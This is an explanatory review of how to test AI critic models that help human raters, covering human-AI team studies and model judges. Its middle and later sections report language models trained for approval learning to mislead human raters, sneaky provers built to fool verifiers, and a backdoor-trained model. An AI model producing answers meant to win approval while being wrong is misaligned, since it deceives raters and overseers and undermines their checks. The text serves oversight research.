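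How closely a model's accuracy matched that of people using it also depended on the test format. The average difference was 21 percentage points when the model could reply only with the letter of an answer, and 10 points when it could reply freely, as it does in a conversation. A critic's scores should likewise be more useful if evaluators calculate them from the exact text that raters will see.

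This study tested only two models, and they answered questions rather than criticising answers. Its results show that a large advantage on a benchmark can become a small one for users, but two models are far too few to establish how users' benefit depends on benchmark scores.

In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, participants had to distinguish between two kinds of signal, either unaided or with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The aids differed only in reliability, and the two more reliable ones improved participants' performance. This supports a link between an aid's accuracy and its benefit, but the aid gave a simple signal, so participants had no argument to read or check.

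### What hundreds of experiments on human-AI teams found

Many more studies compare people assisted by AI with people alone and AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments, expressing each as Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation of individual results. If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 would be a difference of about 5 points.

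People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). The teams did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

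| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks, but people using it were right 69% of the time on one and 90% on the other. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. People and the AI may also have made mistakes on different birds, giving each more chances to correct the other.

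The comparison with people alone is more relevant for critics that only write complaints, because these critics give no verdict that could replace the rater's. Most of these experiments used assistants that recommended a complete decision, so the average effects may not apply to critics.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the negative average partly reflects how researchers designed the experiments. They reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Without that feedback, people have little chance to discover when the AI is reliable.

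Among the results with AI explanations, teams tended to do better than both partners when participants received feedback (g = 0.30), and clearly did worse than the better partner when they didn't (g = −0.31). But the feedback group has only 24 results, and the plausible range for its effect includes zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues say only experiments that vary feedback directly can settle the question.

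They also cite an objection by Hullman and colleagues that some experiments of this kind don't give participants enough information to identify the correct answer, so even a perfectly rational person would fail. A poor result in such an experiment is weak evidence of poor judgement. Evaluators of critics can avoid the problem by checking that an expert with the raters' material and tools can reach the right verdict.

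Recchia and colleagues point out that the overall disadvantage disappears in the experiments from 2022 and 2023, so it might apply only to older systems. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found it again in a larger analysis of newer systems, which combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that included the AI alone, they did worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). Explanations were now associated with a larger improvement over people alone.

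AI agents found the papers and extracted the results for this analysis. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so the average benefit may be too high. In both meta-analyses, results differed greatly between experiments, so the averages don't reliably predict how a particular critic will affect a particular group of raters.

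### Model judges as stand-ins for raters

Developers can avoid the cost of human trials by having another language model read the answers and critiques and give the verdicts. Recchia and colleagues cite work by Kenton and colleagues that used weaker models in place of human judges to compare methods of supervising AI. A model can judge thousands of answers with and without a critic, which makes small effects of the critic much easier to detect.

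But a model may react to critiques differently from people. It doesn't tire of reading long critiques, and it may know facts that raters don't. It may also share the critic's blind spots. Matching the raters' overall accuracy with one critic doesn't show that the stand-in reacts as they do. Here is an invented case:

| | Human raters | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the critic is right | 82% | 72% |
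| Accuracy when the critic is wrong | 49% | 64% |
| Overall, if the critic is right 60% of the time | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Overall, if the critic is right 90% of the time | 78.7% | 71.2% |

In a trial of the weaker critic, the model judge appears to be a perfect substitute for human raters, but it would underestimate the benefit of the better critic by 7.5 percentage points. Evaluators should therefore test several critics and, for each, compare the model judge with human raters separately on answers where the critic is right and answers where it is wrong.

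Training a simulator on records of real people can improve its predictions. Chang and colleagues built a model that imitates a user's side of the conversation and trained it on part of their data. Training raised the correlation between predicted and actual user accuracy by 0.22 to 0.26 on questions the simulator had not seen. A developer choosing between new critics also needs to test whether the simulator can predict how people will react to a critic missing from its training data.

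Until a stand-in passes such a test, developers can use it to discard very poor critics and choose which of the rest to try with people, but its results are weak evidence for choosing between two similar critics.

### The missing study

No published trial seems to have directly tested whether a critic's precision and recall predict how much it helps raters. Such a trial would need many critics with different scores, a single pool of raters randomly assigned to them, and a mix of answers with known errors and answers with none. An unassisted group would judge the same answers so that evaluators could calculate added recall as well as ordinary recall. They could then check which scores best predict the improvement in raters' verdicts.

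ChatBench comes closest to testing this, with a common pool of users and known answers, but it has only two models and neither is a critic. Bartlett and McCarley varied reliability within one task but used a simple aid. Jain and colleagues varied the display and kept the model the same, which answers a different question. The CriticGPT study compared several critics on precision and recall, but it tested raters' verdicts only on competition programs and with a single critic.

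The number of critics matters as much as the number of ratings. Suppose the measured correlation between a score and the benefit to raters is 0.6. With 12 critics, the 95% interval would be about 0.04 to 0.87, so the score might predict the benefit very well or hardly at all. With 30 critics, the interval would be about 0.31 to 0.79.

Each critic also needs enough ratings. If raters are right about 70% of the time, 400 independent ratings per critic give a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. If the critics' true effects vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, this noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.6 to about 0.52 on average. With 30 critics, the trial would need 12,000 assisted ratings, plus those of the unassisted group.

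Researchers can edit one critic's output to create versions with different precision and recall, instead of training 30 separate models. After experts mark each complaint as true or false, researchers can delete true complaints to lower recall or add false ones to lower precision. Random assignment to these versions would also show whether precision and recall themselves cause the effect on raters, because everything else about the critic stays the same. Edited critiques may be less natural than those of real critics, so the trial should include several unedited critics to check that the results also apply to them.

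## How is a critic tested against answers that mislead?

A critic's average recall doesn't carry over to answers that somebody has selected for winning approval. Suppose 100 wrong answers contain 90 plain errors, which a critic catches 90% of the time, and 10 misleading ones, which it catches 30% of the time. Its recall is 84%. A developer keeps only the answers that pass, runs the same critic on them again, and again keeps those that pass:

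| | Plain errors | Misleading errors | Recall on these answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong answers | 90 | 10 | 84% |
| Answers that passed once | 9 | 7 | 64% |
| Answers that passed twice | 0.9 | 4.9 | 39% |

The critic is the same in all three rows, but selection has removed most of the errors it catches easily. Training for approval can have a larger effect, because a model can learn to make more of the errors checkers miss.

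### Raters before and after training for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect on human raters. They compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks:

- For reading questions, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for it. Each rater had three minutes to decide which answer was right.
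- For programming problems, the model wrote a program. Each rater had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on tests of their own.

The reading task had two versions of the training reward, one that imitated people's judgements of arguments about such questions and one that imitated general preferences between chatbot replies. The programming reward required only that a program pass the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

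| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | +24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | +23.5 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 points |

These changes are in percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives them as percentages. Relative to the starting rates, the increases are 50–62%. The models' own accuracy barely changed. Raters didn't put in less effort after training, since they used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly more time than before on programs.

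Wen and colleagues counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each reading question had two options, so the model must have chosen the same wrong one both times. The higher acceptance rate after training therefore comes from how it argued. For a programming problem, the two wrong programs can contain different bugs. In one example, the program written after training passed every test that the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, while the one written before training passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests.

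Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that ordinary RLHF would have this effect. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's judgement, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the answering model could rarely work out the right answer. The reward models didn't see the stories and could only judge how plausible an argument sounded.

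A rerun of the reading task with the general reward used a newer model, complete stories and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. Another run kept the newer model but truncated the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains much of the difference in accuracy, but the original pattern also depended on other parts of the set-up.

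Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human trial or rerun the other reading setting. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't retrain the programming model. They report that Wen's team defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation, although Wen's paper hadn't mentioned it. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think the reported effects are probably inflated.

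The trial is good evidence that training for approval can produce wrong answers that raters accept more often, but weak evidence of how often ordinary training does this. Evaluators could still use such answers to test a critic, because raters accepted them, though Wen and colleagues didn't test one.

### Three sources of misleading answers

Evaluators can get misleading answers from people who hide flaws, from a filter that keeps the errors a critic missed, or from training and selection for approval. The table lists them from the weakest test to the strongest:

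| Source | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes a flaw to be hard to notice | The misleading summaries in the trial by Saunders and colleagues | Covers only the flaws that people think of |
| Someone keeps the errors that a critic missed | The planted bugs in the CriticGPT study | Lowers the score of the critic used as the filter |
| A model learns to win approval, or someone selects its most convincing answers | The trained models in the study by Wen and colleagues | Depends on whose approval the answers had to win |

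A method that detects deliberately built flaws can fail on flaws that arise from training. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that its developers had trained to write them when given a hidden cue (AUC 0.993). The detector did little better than guessing on programs from Wen's own RLHF-trained model. A critic reads the answer instead of the model's internal activity, so its results on deliberate flaws might carry over better, but evaluators would have to test that.

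### How filtering distorts a comparison

Suppose evaluators plant 1,000 errors and keep those that critic L misses in at least one of three attempts, the rule that OpenAI's contractors loosely followed. Critic L always finds 600 of the errors, finds another 200 half of the time, and never finds the other 200:

| | Errors planted | Errors kept | Found by L in a new attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| L always finds them | 600 | 0 | 0 |
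| L finds them half of the time | 200 | 175 | 87.5 |
| L never finds them | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 375 | 87.5 |

Critic L's recall is 70% on all the errors but 23% on those the filter kept. If critic M also has a recall of 70%, and its misses are unrelated to L's, it will still find 70% of the kept errors. Two equally good critics then appear to differ by 47 percentage points. If M tends to miss the same errors as L, the filter lowers M's score too, though usually by less.

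*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports a similar bias in tests of question-answering models. The ranking of the models changed with the model used to filter the questions, and a filtered set could be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter. The paper also suggests that the rankings may be unstable because a stronger filter leaves more questions on which every model is close to guessing, so the order depends more on chance.

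Evaluators can reduce the bias by filtering with a critic that is not part of the comparison. They can also use several filters from different developers and report each critic's recall separately for each filter. If they include the filter critic in the comparison, they need to run it again on the kept errors, because reusing the attempts that selected those errors would count chance misses as a weakness. For example, if the filter critic L missed each error purely by chance, with a probability of 30%, its recall in a new attempt would still be 70%.

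Filtering also raises the share of wrong labels among the answers it keeps. Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers recorded as wrong are actually right, and a critic has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It passes 97 of the 970 wrong answers and about 28 of the 30 right ones. The share of wrong labels therefore rises from 3% of the original answers to about 23% of the critic's apparent misses, so experts should recheck the answers that a filter keeps.

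Wrong labels can create a large apparent effect. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. A judging model appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the program. The researchers traced this increase to faulty tests and descriptions. An automated review later found quality problems in 57% of the tasks.

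### Answers trained or selected to pass

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a direct test of a verifier, a model that scores solutions. A "sneaky prover" learns to write wrong solutions that get high scores, while a "helpful prover" learns to write convincing, correct ones. The verifier trains on solutions from both over several rounds.

In the study, an attack succeeds if training a prover to maximise the verifier's score leaves fewer than 20% of its solutions correct. Evaluators can record how many training steps this takes. A verifier that fails after 1,000 steps is harder to mislead than one that fails after 100, provided the attacking models start with the same ability. The study's sneaky prover needed more and more steps as the verifier's training progressed. People with limited time also judged the sneaky prover's solutions from different rounds,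 so the researchers could compare the effect on the verifier with the effect on raters.

Selection is an easier test to run because it doesn't require training the answering model. Evaluators mix equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, take the one the verifier scores highest, and check whether it is right. Suppose 2% of wrong solutions score higher than every right one. The verifier then picks a wrong solution about 10% of the time when the mix contains 5 wrong solutions, and 64% of the time when it contains 50 (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The verifier's average accuracy would hardly reveal this weakness, so evaluators should repeat the test with larger numbers of solutions.

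Both tests use a score. For a critic that writes complaints, evaluators also have to check that it names the right flaw.

The results also depend on whether the misleading answers had to convince raters, the critic, or raters using the critic. Answers that convince raters show whether the critic can find errors that raters miss. Answers from a model trained against the critic show the critic's weak points, but raters may find some of those errors obvious. Answers selected because raters accepted them even with the critic's help are the hardest for the two together, though collecting them takes many human judgements.

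### The same error in plain and misleading form

Misleading answers may contain harder errors than plain ones, or concern harder subjects. To separate the effect of presentation, evaluators can prepare two versions of the same answer with the same error, one plain and one misleading, and have experts confirm that the error is equally serious in both. A critic reviews each version without seeing the other. With 200 such pairs, its results might be:

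| | Misleading version: found | Misleading version: missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version: found | 110 | 60 | 170 |
| Plain version: missed | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Recall is 85% on the plain versions and 60% on the misleading ones, a difference of 25 points with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. The table also shows that, of the 170 errors the critic found in plain form, it missed 60 in the misleading versions because of how they were presented.

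Evaluators should report a critic's score on its worst category of misleading answers as well as its average. If a critic finds 90% of the errors in nine categories and 20% in a tenth of the same size, its average is 83%. A model trained against the critic will tend to make errors from the tenth category, so the critic's later performance may be closer to 20%.

The lowest of several results is often low by chance. If a critic's true recall is 80% in each of ten categories, and evaluators test 20 errors per category, the lowest measured recall will average about 66%. Evaluators therefore need to retest the worst category with new errors before they conclude that the critic is weaker there.

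### Correct answers that are just as persuasive

A critic can score well on misleading answers simply by objecting to a persuasive style. Evaluators can detect this only if they also test it on correct answers written in the same style. Here is an invented critic:

| Answers | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Misleading wrong answers | 75% |
| Plain correct answers | 5% |
| Persuasive correct answers | 45% |

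If a tenth of the answers are wrong, a false-alarm rate of 5% implies a precision of 62.5%. Precision falls to 15.6% if the false-alarm rate is measured on persuasive correct answers instead. Most of the critic's flags would then waste raters' time on correct, well-written answers.

The helpful prover in the 2024 study can supply persuasive correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates finding an answer from presenting it. One model solves the problem, and a second model, called the translator, is assigned with equal probability to write a convincing proof of either the solver's answer or an incorrect one. The translator receives the correct answer even when it has to argue for a wrong one, so it doesn't need to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

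This design was made for training a verifier, but it would also suit a test because the same model writes both kinds of proof. However, the solver's own answer may be wrong, so evaluators have to label every proof by comparing its answer with the known one, and they also have to check the steps.

### Several chances to pass

If somebody can submit an answer repeatedly, one mistaken approval may be enough. Suppose a critic misses each error with a probability of 20%, independently on every attempt. The probability that it passes a flawed answer at least once in five tries is

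1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, or 67%

A critic that always misses the same 20% of errors has the same recall, but it passes only 20% of flawed answers however often they come back. Evaluators can tell such critics apart by running each one many times on the same answers. If mᵢ is the probability that the critic passes flawed answer i, the share of N flawed answers that pass at least once in k independent tries is

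(1 / N) × Σ [1 − (1 − mᵢ)ᵏ]

A developer can instead accept an answer only if several fresh runs of the critic all pass it. If the critic's misses were independent across runs, a flawed answer would pass five runs only 0.03% of the time, but an answer with an error that the critic always misses would still pass. This rule also rejects more good answers. If the critic raises false alarms 10% of the time, only 59% of clean answers would pass all five runs.

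When a model revises its answer after each critique, the attempts are no longer independent. In *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026), one copy of GPT-5.5-Pro writes a mathematical proof and another criticises it. The critic usually remembers the earlier drafts, but the system resets its memory every three rounds. If a critic with memory accepts a proof, a fresh critic has to check it too.

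The system attempted ten research problems in a competition judged by expert referees. On the tenth problem, the critic with memory accepted drafts at seven iterations, but fresh critics rejected every one. The referees later found that the solution made partial progress but needed major revisions. A developer who relied only on the critic with memory would have accepted a flawed proof at the first of those iterations.

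Schmitt and colleagues conclude that an independent check can be important once a critic has seen earlier drafts. The seven cases don't prove that memory made the critic more lenient, because fresh critics saw only drafts that the other critic had already accepted. If both kinds of critic independently accepted 20% of flawed drafts, fresh critics would still reject all seven drafts about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). To measure the effect of memory, evaluators would have to run both kinds of critic on every draft, including those the critic with memory rejected.

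Fresh critics made mistakes too. On the eighth problem, the system accepted a proof that the referees rejected because it relied on a technical claim its references didn't support. Schmitt and colleagues later gave the proof to GPT-5.5-Pro again. The model partly identified the weak point but treated it as minor until given a human solution. A test that only checked whether the critic mentioned the flaw might have counted this as a success, so evaluators should also score how serious the critic says the flaw is. On the third problem, the critic rejected every draft, although the referees judged the final proof correct apart from minor revisions.

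### Critics that accept the answer's framing

A critic may check every step of an answer and still miss that the answer solves the wrong problem. In separate trials of ProofCouncil, the researchers who had posed the problems reviewed 21 solutions, two of which solved an easier version of the problem. Schmitt and colleagues point out that the critic is unlikely to notice such a mistake because it shares the answer's author's reading of the question.

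*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) measured how often critics fail this way. One model answered a question and defended its answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples and applying it to a grid. The correct verdicts came from hidden tests for the programming problems and target grids for the puzzles.

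The paper reports the critics' errors as shares of all answers. Dividing them by the share of wrong or right answers gives a clearer picture:

| Critic and task | Wrong answers endorsed, share of all answers | Share of wrong answers | Right answers rejected, share of all answers | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | 8.3% | 22% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, puzzles | 20.2% | 51% | 1.7% | 3% |
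| gpt-oss-120B, code | 17.3% | 53% | 3.0% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, code | 7.2% | 27% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 13.0% | 37% | 10.7% | 16% |

The critics wrongly endorsed 7–20% of all answers, or 22–53% of the incorrect answers. In 85–100% of the wrong endorsements reviewed, the critic had adopted the answer's framing, such as its rule for a puzzle. The hidden tests establish that the endorsements were wrong, but the finding about framing comes from Claude Opus, which labelled the transcripts without a human check. The review didn't cover the critic Qwen3.5-35B.

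In the paper's pilot work on mathematics, a question about giving candy to 25 students had an ambiguous condition. The answering model chose one interpretation and arrived at 300. The critic confirmed the calculation under that interpretation and endorsed the answer, but the official answer was different. Evaluators could measure how much an explanation's framing matters by giving a critic the same wrong answers with and without their explanations and comparing recall.

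The critics invented objections much less often than they endorsed wrong answers, except for Qwen3.5-35B, where the two rates were closer. On code, they often supported false objections with incorrect traces of the program. In one case, a critic skipped a step that reduces a counter and claimed that a correct program would print −1 instead of 3. When the answering model pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the faulty trace. According to the paper, such traces may convince a reader who isn't running the program, while a false rule for a puzzle may be easier to refute with the examples.

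This study used answering models that had not been trained to mislead, so its rates don't show how the critics would do against models trained to get past them. The judges were also language models, so the study doesn't show how human raters would respond to the same critiques. Among the correct verdicts that were reviewed, one judge, gpt-oss-20B, had done its own checking in 67–82% without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. In a trial with people, evaluators could look for the same drop by recording whether raters run the code or open the source themselves before accepting the critic's claims.
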